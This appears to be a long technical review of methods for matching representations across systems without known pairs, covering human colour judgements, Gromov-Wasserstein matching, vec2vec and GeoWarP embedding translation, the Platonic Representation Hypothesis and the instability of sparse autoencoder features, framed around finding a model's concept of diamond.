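Suppose people judge three reddish colours and three bluish ones. Every red is 10 units from every blue, and a model agrees. The other distances differ:

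| Pair | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Scarlet and crimson | 2 | 3 |
| Scarlet and pink | 3 | 4 |
| Crimson and pink | 4 | 2 |
| Navy and azure | 3 | 4 |
| Navy and turquoise | 4 | 5 |
| Azure and turquoise | 5 | 3 |

Under the correct pairing, the Pearson correlation between the two tables is 0.96, because the nine distances between the two colour groups are large in both tables and the six distances within the groups are small in both. But the only pairing that fits perfectly gets every colour wrong. It matches scarlet to crimson, crimson to pink and pink to scarlet, and rotates the three blues in the same way. The small distances within each group determine which colours are matched, but they have little effect on the correlation, which mostly measures agreement about the two groups.

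Matching can also succeed at a correlation of 0.7. In simulations by Kawakita and colleagues, pairs of tables that all correlated at about 0.7 had matching rates ranging from almost perfect to chance.

The researchers suspect that a local difference caused the matching to fail between people with typical and colour-blind vision. Reds and greens lie close together for the colour-blind groups and far apart for the others, while the rest of the two colour spaces looks similar. Yet the method failed on nearly all the colours, not only reds and greens. Gromov-Wasserstein matching fits all the colours at once, so a difference in one region can make a wrong overall match fit best.

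### The inverted spectrum

Philosophers have long asked whether two people could see colours differently without anyone noticing. In John Locke's version, which Keith Allen describes in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, a tomato looks to one person the way grass looks to another, and vice versa. Both learned to call tomatoes red and grass green, so no one can tell the difference from what they say.

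A person's similarity judgements could reveal that their colours are inverted, unless the inversion is a symmetry of colour space. Suppose the hues lay evenly around a circle, with red, yellow, green and blue at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Reflecting the circle across the yellow–blue axis would swap red with green but leave all the distances between hues unchanged, so similarity judgements could not reveal the swap. For example, red and green would still be equally far from yellow.

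Measured colour space is lopsided, however. *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context* (2024) describes it as an asymmetric cone and notes that blues can look darker than yellows. Because strong yellows are close to white and strong blues are closer to black, someone who saw blue in place of yellow would judge lemons to be more like coal than like snow, and other people would notice. Also swapping black with white would avoid this mismatch, but the combined inversion would still have to preserve every other relation. A red-green swap doesn't produce this mismatch, so only some further asymmetry could reveal the swap.

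The matching experiments test all such inversions together. For groups of people with typical vision, the right colour was almost always among the top five candidates. That would be hard to explain if a mirror image of colour space fitted as well as the correct matching, because the search should then return the mirror image about half the time and match most colours to ones far from the right answer. Human colour space is evidently asymmetric enough to rule out such inversions despite the noise in people's ratings, at least when the ratings are averaged over many people.

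Averages can hide differences between individuals. In *Triadic comparisons reveal representational motifs in human color perception*, Zimnicki and Rogers fitted a separate space to each person's judgements of 58 colours and found that people's spaces differ reliably. According to Kawakita and colleagues, matching two individuals by the Gromov-Wasserstein method would probably take more than 4,000 judgements from each.

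Allen argues that even a perfect match would not show that two people have the same experiences, since a language model can match human colour judgements without experiencing colour. Kawakita's team agrees that matching structure is necessary but not sufficient for having the same experience. Finding diamond in an AI's model doesn't require settling this question. It only requires identifying which item corresponds to the concept, which is possible when the relational structure is lopsided.

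### A signature for each concept

Everyday concepts differ in many more ways than colours, which vary along only a few dimensions, so each should have a more distinctive place among the others. Roads and Love call a concept's pattern of similarities to other concepts its signature. They argue that the same signature should recur in different systems because those systems all reflect the same world. For example, foxes, rabbits and owls appear together in both stories and photographs.

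Their score for a mapping measures how well the two similarity tables agree under it. The score predicted accuracy well for both images and sounds. Across sampled mappings of 332 concepts between text and sound recordings, the correlation between score and accuracy was 0.92.

The right mapping still didn't always score best. Roads and Love measured this with alignment strength, which is 1 if no wrong mapping scores higher than the right one and 0 if all of them do. For text and images, it averaged 0.50 for sets of ten concepts and 0.945 for sets of 59. Adding sound as a third system raised these averages to 0.61 and 0.954, so it helped more with the smaller sets.

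A strength of 0.945 is less reassuring than it sounds, because it means that some wrong matchings scored higher than the correct one. A search for the best score finds the correct matching only if no wrong one scores higher, and there are about 10^80 ways to match 59 concepts.

Noise makes them more common. When Roads and Love added noise to the image embeddings, the strength fell from about 0.99 to 0.85, and combining several noisy versions brought it back to about 0.95. They also replaced the human-annotated image data with embeddings that a network computed from pixels, using one random photograph per concept, and still found fairly high strength. The concepts were still ones that people had chosen for the image collection.

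Some sets of concepts are easier to match than others of the same size. In the smallest sets, the words children learn first had a strength of 0.65, compared with 0.53 for random words. *Systems alignment in concept learning* (Aho, Love and Roads, 2023) attributes this to the many close connections among early concepts, and suggests that relations between near neighbours are especially stable across systems. An engineer looking for a model's concept of diamond might therefore do better with a dense set of minerals and gems than with random words.

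### Searching among 1,854 objects

In *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences*, Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) used the Gromov-Wasserstein method to search for the best mapping, whereas Roads and Love had scored mappings without searching for the best one. Their human data came from 4.7 million judgements in which people chose the odd one out of three pictures of objects. They matched these data with the internal embeddings of 27 image-recognition models, using the same 1,854 pictures.

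The method worked best on a version of CLIP, a type of model trained on images and their captions. It matched 26.2% of the objects exactly, or about 486, while random guessing would match one on average. For several of the best CLIP models, it matched about half of the objects to something in the right category, such as animals or tools. For some models trained on labelled photographs, it matched about 10% of the objects exactly. For models trained on images alone, it did no better than chance.

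Ordinary correlations barely distinguished these models. They were about 0.5 for CLIP and about 0.4 for models trained on labels and most models trained on images alone.

For many of the models trained with labels or captions, the plan with the lowest misfit matched objects no better than chance, even though one of the other 500 plans matched about 10% of them. The researchers could recognise the better plan only because they knew the answers, so an engineer without labels would have chosen the wrong one.

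Human judgements can fail to match each other in a similar way. In *The similarity structures between visual judgment and verbal description align*, Liao, Sawayama and Xiao (2024) compared how people judged stimuli by eye with how they described them in words. The two similarity structures matched by broad category but not item by item.

In all of these experiments, both sides also had the same 93 colours or the same 1,854 objects, so every item had a counterpart. Someone searching an unfamiliar world model would first have to decide which of its items to compare.

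### How much depends on human language

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had learned from large amounts of human writing, including a lot about colour. The prompt also described the task as being about people's descriptions. Kawakita and colleagues point out that their participants spoke English and that most of the models' training text was probably in English, which may have strengthened the match. The result therefore can't show that a system without human language would organise colour in the same way.

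The objects experiment suggests that language matters. SimCLR matched none of the objects after training on images alone, while some versions that also learned from category labels matched about 10%. Another image-only model, trained on about a billion images, reached only 1.46% even when the researchers picked its best matching plan, so the number of images probably wasn't the obstacle. A model can learn from labels which differences between objects people care about, but it may not be able to learn this from images alone.

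Colour may depend less on labels, because it is visible in the pixels. Igali and Shamoi (2026), in *Beyond Color Geometry*, compared eleven image models with 86 overlapping colour categories based on a survey of 2,496 people. Two masked autoencoders, which are trained without text to fill in hidden parts of pictures, matched the human categories most closely, with a correlation of 0.67. The best of the other models, some of which were trained on captions, reached 0.58. In the objects experiment, a masked autoencoder's correlation with human judgements was only about 0.1.

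However, Igali and Shamoi used known pairs, and a correlation of 0.67 is no higher than the one between GPT-4 and colour-blind people, where matching failed. They also summarise a 2025 comparison of sixteen networks by Wickramanayaka and Oizumi that included Gromov-Wasserstein matching. It suggested that CLIP, which learns from captions, comes closest to the fine detail of human colour judgements. The kind of training that looks most human thus seems to depend on whether the comparison uses people's colour categories or their similarity ratings.

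Kawakita's team matched GPT-4's answers because they had no access to its internal embeddings. Human colour structure may be less visible inside a model than in what it writes. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) compares language models' internal states with a standard colour space, again using known pairs. The two agreed best in the middle stages of the models' calculations and less well near the output, where the models prepare to predict words. Agreement was also better for descriptions that contained a basic colour word.

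In *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026), models that process both images and text had to choose the colour that best fits a word. They could approximate broad colour categories but rarely matched the specific shades people agreed on. Some chose pink for "ruby" and green for "wheat".

### Are material kinds lopsided too?

Inverting the whole system of material concepts, like swapping red and green, probably wouldn't preserve the relations among them. Water is in oceans, clouds and blood, so exchanging it with any other substance would change thousands of relations. Diamond is extremely hard, gold is dense and doesn't tarnish, and few other materials share the properties and uses of either.

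Large-scale asymmetry does not prevent swaps between neighbouring concepts. Colour space is irregular enough to rule out a mirror-image match, yet the method still confused neighbouring shades in about half of its matches between groups of people. Such a mistake hardly matters for colours, but for materials it could mean confusing diamond with cubic zirconia.

Whether diamond and cubic zirconia can be told apart depends on which relations the tables include. People who rate photographs of jewels would probably give the two nearly the same similarities to everything else. A table that included physical properties would separate them, because diamond scratches cubic zirconia, weighs less for its size and conducts heat far better, a difference jewellers use to detect imitations. Both systems would have to contain such relations, and the people making the human table would have to know to ask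 about them.

Adding physical properties could also create a new mismatch. Most people know how diamonds look and what they cost, but not how well they conduct heat. A model trained on laboratory data might arrange minerals mainly by such properties. The colour-blind groups show how serious a difference in one part of the structure can be. The objects experiment offers little evidence on this, because none of the 20 categories it used to score broad matches was a category of materials.

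## Text and image models: matching with no known pairs

Programs can now match the embeddings of two text models almost perfectly without any known pairs, but they match photographs with captions only roughly. Each embedding here stands for a whole passage or photograph instead of a word or a colour. Most colours and words had a counterpart in the other set, but two collections of passages may have no passages in common. A program therefore has to learn a map that takes any vector in one space to the right place in the other, instead of just pairing up two lists.

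### Translating between text encoders

A text encoder turns text into a vector called an embedding, often so that search programs can find texts with similar meanings. Encoders from different families give the same sentence very different vectors, with a cosine near 0. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced vec2vec, a program that translates between encoders without using any text that both have processed. They were concerned about security, because a thief who steals a database of embeddings from an unknown encoder could translate them into the space of a familiar one and work out what the original texts were about.

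vec2vec extends the adversarial training that MUSE used for words. MUSE adjusted a single rotation, while vec2vec trains small neural networks that carry each encoder's vectors into a shared space and out again. Training pushes the networks towards four conditions:

- A discriminator can't distinguish translated vectors from the target encoder's own, or tell which encoder a vector in the shared space came from.
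- A vector that enters the shared space and returns to its own encoder's space ends up where it started.
- A vector that goes to the other encoder's space and back also ends up where it started.
- Pairs of texts keep the same similarity after translation.

Only the last condition directly concerns relations between texts. When Jha and colleagues removed it, accuracy for one pair of encoders fell from 91% to zero. Accuracy also fell to zero without the round trip between encoders, without the discriminator in the shared space, or without tuning the program's settings.

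They trained each translator on one encoder's vectors for a million passages and the other's vectors for a million different passages, all from a collection of search queries and Wikipedia answers. To test a translator, they gave both encoders the same 8,192 new passages, translated one set of vectors and found each translated vector's nearest neighbour in the other set. Five encoders make 20 combinations of source and target, and the nearest neighbour was the right passage 82% to 100% of the time, depending on the combination.

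Three of the encoders were derived from the same earlier model, BERT, and in the six combinations among them, the vectors matched at least 99% of the time without translation. For the other 14 combinations, untranslated vectors did no better than chance, yet vec2vec's accuracy ranged from 82% to 100%. MUSE, by contrast, had failed to match English words with English words when the two sets of embeddings came from different algorithms. Jha and colleagues limit their claim to networks trained on the same kind of data with the same objective.

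Matching encyclopaedia passages is also easier than it sounds, because two random passages are rarely about nearly the same thing. Jha and colleagues also tested the same translators on 8,192 medical records, which are more alike. Accuracy for unrelated encoders ranged from 1% to 60%, and in the worst case the right record ranked about 1,400th on average. The records' unfamiliar vocabulary probably explains part of the drop, and their similarity to one another may explain some of the rest.

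vec2vec is also unstable. Out of 15 runs between related encoders, 14 reached 80% accuracy within a fixed training time, but only 3 out of 15 did so between unrelated ones. Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs for their main results.

They also translated between ordinary encoders and the text side of CLIP, with accuracies from 0% to 72%. One of these translators helped a text-only encoder search for images. It placed the right photograph among its top 16 candidates out of 5,000 for 23% of captions, compared with 75% for CLIP itself. But CLIP had been trained on known image-text pairs, so this experiment doesn't show that structure alone can connect images with text.

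### Clusters as landmarks

Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, replaced the adversarial training with a simpler and more reliable method. Two random collections of passages contain different sentences but should cover similar themes, so mini-vec2vec sorts each collection into 20 clusters of similar passages. It then looks for the pairing of clusters that best matches the similarities between clusters in one collection to those in the other. It does this 30 times because a single attempt often goes wrong.

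The program then uses the matched clusters as landmarks, describing every passage by its similarity to each of the 600 cluster centres from the 30 attempts. Passages with similar descriptions should have similar meanings, even if they come from different encoders. The program pairs each passage with the average of the 50 passages whose descriptions are most like its own, finds the best rotation for these pairs, and refines it by repeated matching.

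Dar tested the same five encoders with 60,000 passages instead of vec2vec's two million. Accuracy was between 96% and 100% for every combination and barely varied over three runs. Each run took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while vec2vec needed one to seven days on a graphics processor. One pair of encoders often gave worse results until Dar raised the number of clusters to 30, and even then accuracy occasionally fell to about 90%.

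Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry as a Rosetta Stone*, developed the cluster method into a program called GeoWarP and used it to match images with text. For images and captions, it works as follows:

1. Subtract the average vector from each set and scale every vector to length 1.
2. Draw 10,000 vectors at random from each set, divide each sample into 30 clusters and compute the clusters' centres.
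3. Find the one-to-one pairing of image clusters with text clusters that gives the highest score on a measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thirty times with new samples, and combine the results into one rough translation.
5. Use this translation to pair individual images with individual captions, and solve the Procrustes problem for these pairs.
6. Draw new samples, pair them as well as the current rotation allows, and solve the Procrustes problem again. Repeat this 100 times.

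CKA measures how well two similarity tables agree under a given pairing. Let K(i, j) be the dot product of centres i and j in one space, after subtracting the average centre, and L(i, j) the dot product of their partners in the other. Then

CKA = Σ K(i, j) L(i, j) / √(Σ K(i, j)² × Σ L(i, j)²)

where each sum runs over all i and j. This is the cosine between the two tables, treated as long lists of numbers. Changing the pairing only reorders L, so the denominator stays the same and the program only has to maximise the numerator. Schnaus and colleagues show that this is nearly the same problem as Gromov-Wasserstein matching, restricted to one-to-one pairings.

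Suppose an image model's clusters for dogs, cats and trains have centres at (2, 1), (2, −0.5) and (−4, −0.5), and a text model's clusters form an exact copy. The right pairing has a CKA of 1. Swapping dogs with cats lowers it only to 0.997, while the other four wrong pairings score between 0.28 and 0.36. A little noise could therefore make the program confuse dogs with cats, but confusing either with trains would take a lot more noise.

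Using clusters makes the search manageable. Thirty cluster centres still have about 10^32 possible pairings, but good solvers exist for problems of this size. Schnaus and colleagues compared several ways of finding the first match between two text encoders. VecMap's method of sorting each item's similarities did no better than chance, and Gromov-Wasserstein matching of individual passages did little better. Cluster matching was almost perfect on the same data. The encoders therefore shared enough structure to be matched, but the older searches had missed it.

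### How well images match captions

Schnaus and colleagues used FOSCTTM, the average fraction of candidates that rank ahead of the true match. It is 0 for a perfect match and 0.5 for random guessing. The table also converts it into the average number of wrong candidates, out of 10,000, that would rank ahead of the true match.

| What was matched | FOSCTTM | Wrong candidates ahead, of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
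| Two text encoders | 0.0000 | fewer than 1 |
| Images and captions from the same dataset | 0.154 | 1,540 |
| Images and captions from different datasets | 0.236 | 2,360 |
| Images and captions by CLIP, which learned from 400 million pairs | 0.0006 | 6 |
| Random guessing | 0.5 | 5,000 |

The figure for text encoders is an average over ten combinations. In the same tests, vec2vec averaged 0.41 and was at or near chance for five of the ten. The vec2vec averages include failed runs, whereas Jha and colleagues had reported only the best runs.

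The image results cover all 21 combinations of seven vision models and three language models. The vision models were trained on images without captions, and GeoWarP was never given an image together with its own caption. GeoWarP beat mini-vec2vec, which averaged 0.223, on 17 of the 21 combinations.

GeoWarP ranks about 1,540 wrong captions ahead of the right one, so it usually can't match a photograph to its caption. But it does recover the general subject. Schnaus and colleagues translated images into the text space and chose the nearest of ten labels, such as "dog" or "truck". They got 47% right on average, compared with 10% for guessing. With 100 labels, the right one was among the top five for 30% of images, compared with 5% for guessing.

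The averages also hide large differences between models. The vision model DINOv2, combined with the language model Qwen3-8B, reached a FOSCTTM of 0.020, which means that out of 10,000 captions, about 200 wrong ones would rank ahead of the right one. To get this result, Schnaus and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to imagine what each caption would look like, and averaged its internal states as it wrote a description. This worked well for short captions but badly for long ones, probably because long captions already contain the visual details.

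The same technique explains most of the drop in the test with images and captions from different datasets, where the captions were whole paragraphs. The other two language models did about as well as before. The images and captions didn't need to describe the same scenes, which is encouraging for structural matching.

But they did need to describe the same kinds of things. People had written all the captions to describe photographs. Schnaus and colleagues point out that much of the text on the web doesn't describe anything visible, so its structure may have less in common with the structure of images. As with the English and Finnish texts, a difference in subject matter could make matching much harder.

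Correct clusters can also be matched with the wrong partners. In one biological test, GeoWarP compared measurements of gene activity with measurements of how open the DNA was, using cells from four laboratory cell lines. It separated the four lines, but in a typical run it matched skin cells with leukaemia cells and vice versa. The same mistake in a model of materials could exchange diamond for another substance while leaving both clusters intact.

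### What a few known pairs add

GeoWarP can easily use known pairs. In step 3, the program also compares how similar each cluster is to the known items, which act as fixed landmarks. The Procrustes steps give the known pairs as a group the same weight as all the guessed pairs combined.

Schnaus and colleagues tested this with DINOv2 and Qwen3-8B, giving GeoWarP and seven other methods between 0 and 1,000 known image-caption pairs. With up to 20 pairs, GeoWarP's FOSCTTM was 14 to 28 times lower than that of the best competing method. With 100 pairs, it was about 3 times lower, and with 1,000, an ordinary rotation fitted to the known pairs almost matched it. The competing methods needed 100 to 500 pairs to match GeoWarP's score with none, except for one that never matched it.

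Most models would probably show smaller gains, because this combination already scored 0.020 without pairs, far better than the average of 0.154. A model whose structure resembles human concepts less closely would start from a worse match.

The pairs' effect is easier to see in pictures. Schnaus and colleagues trained an image generator on photographs alone, then used GeoWarP to translate captions into image embeddings that the generator could draw from. Another model answered questions about each picture to check whether it fitted its caption:

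| Known pairs | Correct answers with the encoder MPNet | Correct answers with the encoder Contriever |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 42% |
| 1 | 58% | 46% |
| 10 | 58% | 51% |
| 100 | 62% | 57% |

An arbitrary translation got about a quarter of the answers right, and a system that had learned from tens of millions of pairs got 82%. Pictures made without pairs usually showed the right kind of scene but often lacked details from the caption. Adding pairs improved individual objects.

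MPNet had an advantage because its training data included captions from the dataset used to fit the translation. Contriever, which was not trained on those captions, started from a worse match and gained more from the known pairs.

### Knowing whether a match will work

Structural similarity, measured by CKA, predicts GeoWarP's success well. It accounted for 73% of the variation in FOSCTTM across combinations of vision models, language models and datasets, and 69% across 14 other comparisons, mostly of scientific data. GeoWarP performed close to chance in all six comparisons with a CKA of 0.25 or lower, which included matching galaxy images with the same galaxies' spectra, and brain activity with text.

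This relationship isn't surprising, since GeoWarP chooses its cluster pairings by CKA. It is also loose, so CKA can be a misleading guide to how well GeoWarP matches two datasets. Brain responses from different people looking at photographs had an average CKA of 0.62, and GeoWarP matched them with a FOSCTTM of 0.03. Microscope images of kidney tumours and measurements of gene activity in the same tissue also had a CKA of 0.62, but their FOSCTTM was 0.37.

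The larger difficulty is that computing the CKA of two models requires known pairs. GeoWarP can compute CKA for a proposed pairing of clusters, but a high score doesn't prove the pairing is right. Schnaus and colleagues acknowledge that unpaired data alone can't reliably show whether two spaces are similar enough to match, and that without pairs there is no signal for telling a good run from a bad one.

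Nobody has shown that a score like MUSE's average cosine works reliably for models as different as image and text models. An engineer who ran GeoWarP on an unfamiliar AI would always get a translation, even if the two systems had almost nothing in common.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

GeoWarP's matches between images and text might be rough because today's models are imperfect, in which case better models would make matching more precise. Or images and text might organise the world differently. Researchers have debated this since 2024, when Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that as neural networks grow and learn from more data, their embeddings converge on a shared representation of reality, whatever kind of data they learn from. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things, as images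 and text would be two shadows of the same world.

Huh and colleagues compared vision and language models on 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. They found each image's ten nearest neighbours among the other images, and each caption's ten nearest neighbours among the other captions. Their measure, mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, is the average share of neighbours that an image and its caption have in common. If three of the ten neighbouring captions belong to neighbouring images, the overlap for that pair is 0.3. Better language models had more overlap with vision models.

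Three studies from 2026 examined this evidence and reached different conclusions about what converges.

**Correcting for chance.** Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger models can look more alike for reasons unrelated to meaning. For a fixed number of items, CKA rises with the number of entries per vector, even when the vectors are random and unrelated. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score, so models with more layers have more chances to score high by luck.

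To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs many times and recorded the best score each time. They set a threshold that unrelated data would exceed at most 5% of the time, then rescaled the real score so that the threshold became 0 and a perfect score stayed at 1. For example, if the threshold is 0.4, a raw score of 0.5 becomes (0.5 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4), or about 0.17.

They applied this correction to 204 combinations of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA with vision models from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between ability and nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which items are near each other, but not on the overall arrangement or the exact distances between neighbours.

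In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argued that 1,024 items are too few to test whether image and text models agree on fine details. In a set that small, the nearest neighbour of a car photograph may be the only other vehicle, so the two models can agree because there is no closer match. In a larger set, the nearest neighbour in the image model might be a car photographed from the same angle, while the nearest neighbour in the text model might be a caption about the same make of car.

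They kept the 1,024 items as queries but searched for neighbours in larger collections. For DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, the overlap among ten neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 candidates to 0.008 with 15 million. The overlap stayed stable as the collection grew for two models of the same kind, such as two vision models. It also stayed stable for image and text models when the number of neighbours was kept at 1% of the collection.

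Koepke and colleagues concluded that image and text models have similar broad categories but organise the items within each category differently. Neither stronger language models nor more detailed captions removed the difference. The low overlap limits what a search can recover. If an image model doesn't represent the properties that separate diamond from cubic zirconia, no matching method can find them in that model. The low overlap doesn't mean that either model is wrong, since a photograph can be similar to others in several ways.

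**Separating links from distances.** *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objected that the comparison by Gröger and colleagues had changed two things at once. Nearest-neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. The paper therefore added a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each model, it links all the items into the network with the shortest total length, called a minimum spanning tree. It then measures the share of links that appear in both models' trees.

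For example, suppose one model places four items on a line at 0, 1, 3 and 7, and another places them at 0, 2, 3 and 20. Both trees link each item to the next, so they agree completely even though the distances differ. The nearest neighbours agree for only three of the four items, because the second item is closest to the first in one model and to the third in the other.

You and colleagues found that agreement on links remained after correcting for chance and generally increased with model ability, both locally and globally. They then gave each shared link less weight the more the two models disagreed about its length. As they made this penalty stricter, agreement weakened and rose less with model ability at both scales. They concluded that models converge on which items are related, but much less on exact distances.

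The stricter settings require the two distances to match almost exactly. A link's weight is exp(−d/τ), where d is the difference between the logarithms of the two distances, after rescaling, and τ sets the strictness. If the distances differ by 10%, the link keeps 91% of its weight at the tolerant setting (τ = 1) but less than 0.01% at the moderate one (τ = 0.01). The results rule out nearly exact agreement on distances but are compatible with the approximate agreement that a rotation needs.

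### Whether the findings conflict

Much of the disagreement is about the word "local". Gröger and colleagues count an item's ten nearest neighbours out of 1,024 as local, which is about the nearest 1%. In a collection of 15 million, the nearest 1% would be 150,000 items, which Koepke and colleagues consider coarse. They argue that the local agreement remaining after the correction for chance is the same broad agreement they found. This seems right, since both results are consistent with an image model and a text model agreeing that a photograph shows a car, but not on which other cars it most resembles.

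Gröger et al. and You et al. agree that distances don't converge closely. They disagree about whether anything global converges, and this conflict is only partly resolved. The spanning tree contains links that connect distant groups, which nearest-neighbour lists leave out. But it also always contains each item's link to its nearest neighbour, so the measure isn't purely global. High agreement on the tree could come partly from the local agreement that nobody disputes.

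CKA predicted GeoWarP's success better than nearest-neighbour overlap did, explaining 73% of the variation compared with 40%. This conflicts less with Gröger and colleagues' results than it seems to, because they asked whether CKA rises as models improve, while Schnaus and colleagues asked whether combinations with a higher CKA are easier to match. Schnaus and colleagues also used up to 10,000 items and a less biased version of CKA, which should reduce the inflation. They saw no strong tendency for larger models to match better, although they tested too few to be sure.

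Schnaus and colleagues also measured directly how fine-grained the agreement is, again using known pairs. They divided images and captions into clusters and found that the two models agreed much more on the similarities between cluster centres than on those between items in the same cluster. Most of the agreement remained when they kept only the ten strongest directions of variation in the embeddings, except on nearest-neighbour overlap, which needed about 100 directions.

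Most of the agreement came from pairs of items with a cosine similarity between 0 and 0.6. Treating all cosines above 0.6 as equal made little difference, so image and text models share little of the detail that distinguishes an item's closest neighbours.

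## Features inside language models: whether there are matching units to find

The earlier cases all began with a list of items, such as words, colours or captions. A goal about diamond would have to refer to something inside a network, such as a variable that is high whenever the network is processing diamonds. There is no ready-made list of such variables, so researchers have to extract them before they can match them. Their main tool, the sparse autoencoder, produces a partly different list each time they train it, even on the same network.

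### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

When a language model reads a word, each of its layers produces a vector of numbers called activations. A single number in the vector often responds to several unrelated subjects. One explanation is that models represent more concepts than the vector has numbers, by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly.

A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that rewrites these activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. It works in two steps, which Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write as:

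f = σ(W x + b)

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + b′

Here x is the vector of activations. The first step, the encoder, computes how strongly each of the m dictionary entries is active, and σ sets most of these strengths to zero. The second step, the decoder, multiplies each strength by that entry's direction d and adds up the results. Training adjusts both steps to make the output x̂ close to x, while a penalty discourages many entries from being active at once. A common variant, TopK, has no penalty and keeps only the k strongest entries. For a small model, an autoencoder might represent 768 numbers with 64 active entries out of 16,384.

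Researchers call these entries latents or features. At first, a feature is identified only by an index number, such as 6510. To describe it, a person or another language model reads the passages that activate it most strongly and proposes a meaning, such as "adverbs that express frequency". The description scores well if it predicts which new passages activate the feature. This behavioural test uses inputs that people already understand, so it relies on more than relational structure.

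A good score for a feature's automatic description doesn't prove that the feature is a real unit of the network. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained autoencoders on a copy of the language model GPT-2 that had random weights and no training. Automatic descriptions of the resulting features could still score highly, but few of the features reappeared when the researchers retrained the autoencoders.

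### Repeated runs on one network

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. The autoencoders each had 32,768 features and saw the same text in the same order, differing only in their random starting values.

Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. By this test, the two autoencoders shared 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, a larger model, with dictionaries of about 131,000 features, the figure was 30%. When they trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical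 one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

This method found the pairs by comparing directions, without using relations between features or shared inputs. It could do this because both dictionaries describe the activations of the same network, and so share a set of coordinates. Shared coordinates help even more than a few anchors, but two different networks wouldn't have them. Since there was only one network, the disagreement must come from the autoencoders.

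Many of the unmatched features still had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary responded to small groups of letters inside longer words, and the cosine similarity between the two was only 0.10.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and found more agreement. On average, a feature of one reappeared in about 75% of the others. Around 52% of features reappeared in nearly every run and 10% in almost none. These figures are higher than those for Pythia partly because the test compared only the decoder's directions, which made it easier, and the dictionaries were half the size, which tends to increase agreement.

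Removing the features that reappeared also damaged the network's word predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features. Descriptions of unstable features more often mentioned fragments of words, while descriptions of stable features more often concerned phrases and broader meanings. This is encouraging for a concept like diamond. But longer training did not make all features stable, and the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

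Together, the unstable features occupied much the same part of the activation space in every run, but each run divided it differently, just as two people can describe positions on a map using north and east or using north-east and north-west. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data built from 100 known features. The autoencoders recovered the 80 that pointed in unrelated directions almost every time. The other 20 lay in a single plane, and the features found there reappeared only about a quarter of the time. If diamond belonged to such a group, an engineer could find the right region of the space without finding a unit for diamond.

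Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that autoencoders trained on different amounts of data converge on the same features under four conditions. One condition is that all the best dictionaries contain the same features, apart from their order. This resembles the requirement that a structure have no symmetry, because if different dictionaries were equally good, more data wouldn't determine which one an autoencoder learns.

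They also show that an autoencoder can perform well while its features are still changing. On Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google, they compared an autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens with others trained on fewer. The one trained on 5 million reconstructed the activations almost as well, but only 2% of its features passed the test Paulo and Belrose used, compared with 29% for the one trained on 50 million. This comparison also relied on shared coordinates. Even when the encoder and decoder agree on a feature's partner, the two features can have different meanings. One such pair, from another type of autoencoder, matched a feature for words about cancer and medical research with one for mathematical expressions and computer code.

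### Features that split, combine or absorb each other

The units also change with the size of the dictionary. In one case that Leask and colleagues describe, a small dictionary had a single feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text. A larger dictionary had three, for letters, digits and encoded text. Researchers call this feature splitting.

Larger dictionaries also contain features that smaller ones lack, including some for individual chemical elements. A search for a carbon feature could therefore fail because the dictionary is too small, even if the network represents carbon.

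Leask and colleagues separated the two effects by inserting features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, which again relies on shared coordinates. They took a feature to carry new information if it improved the reconstruction, and to duplicate something already in the smaller dictionary if it made the reconstruction worse. They found both kinds in GPT-2, using dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features.

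Some features in the larger dictionaries resembled several features in the smaller ones, which suggests that enlarging a dictionary can combine concepts as well as split them. The sparsity penalty encourages combining because it reduces the number of active features. A small dictionary might represent a blue square with two features, "blue" and "square", while a large one has room for a single "blue square" feature. When Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first, a feature for Einstein broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. They concluded that no dictionary size is likely to give a unique and complete list of indivisible units.

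*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) reports a less visible problem. In one dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, feature 6510 responded to words that start with S, but not to "short". A different feature, for "short", had absorbed that information. Because "short" always starts with S, the autoencoder can add the S direction to the "short" feature and leave the general feature off, which uses one fewer active feature without losing accuracy.

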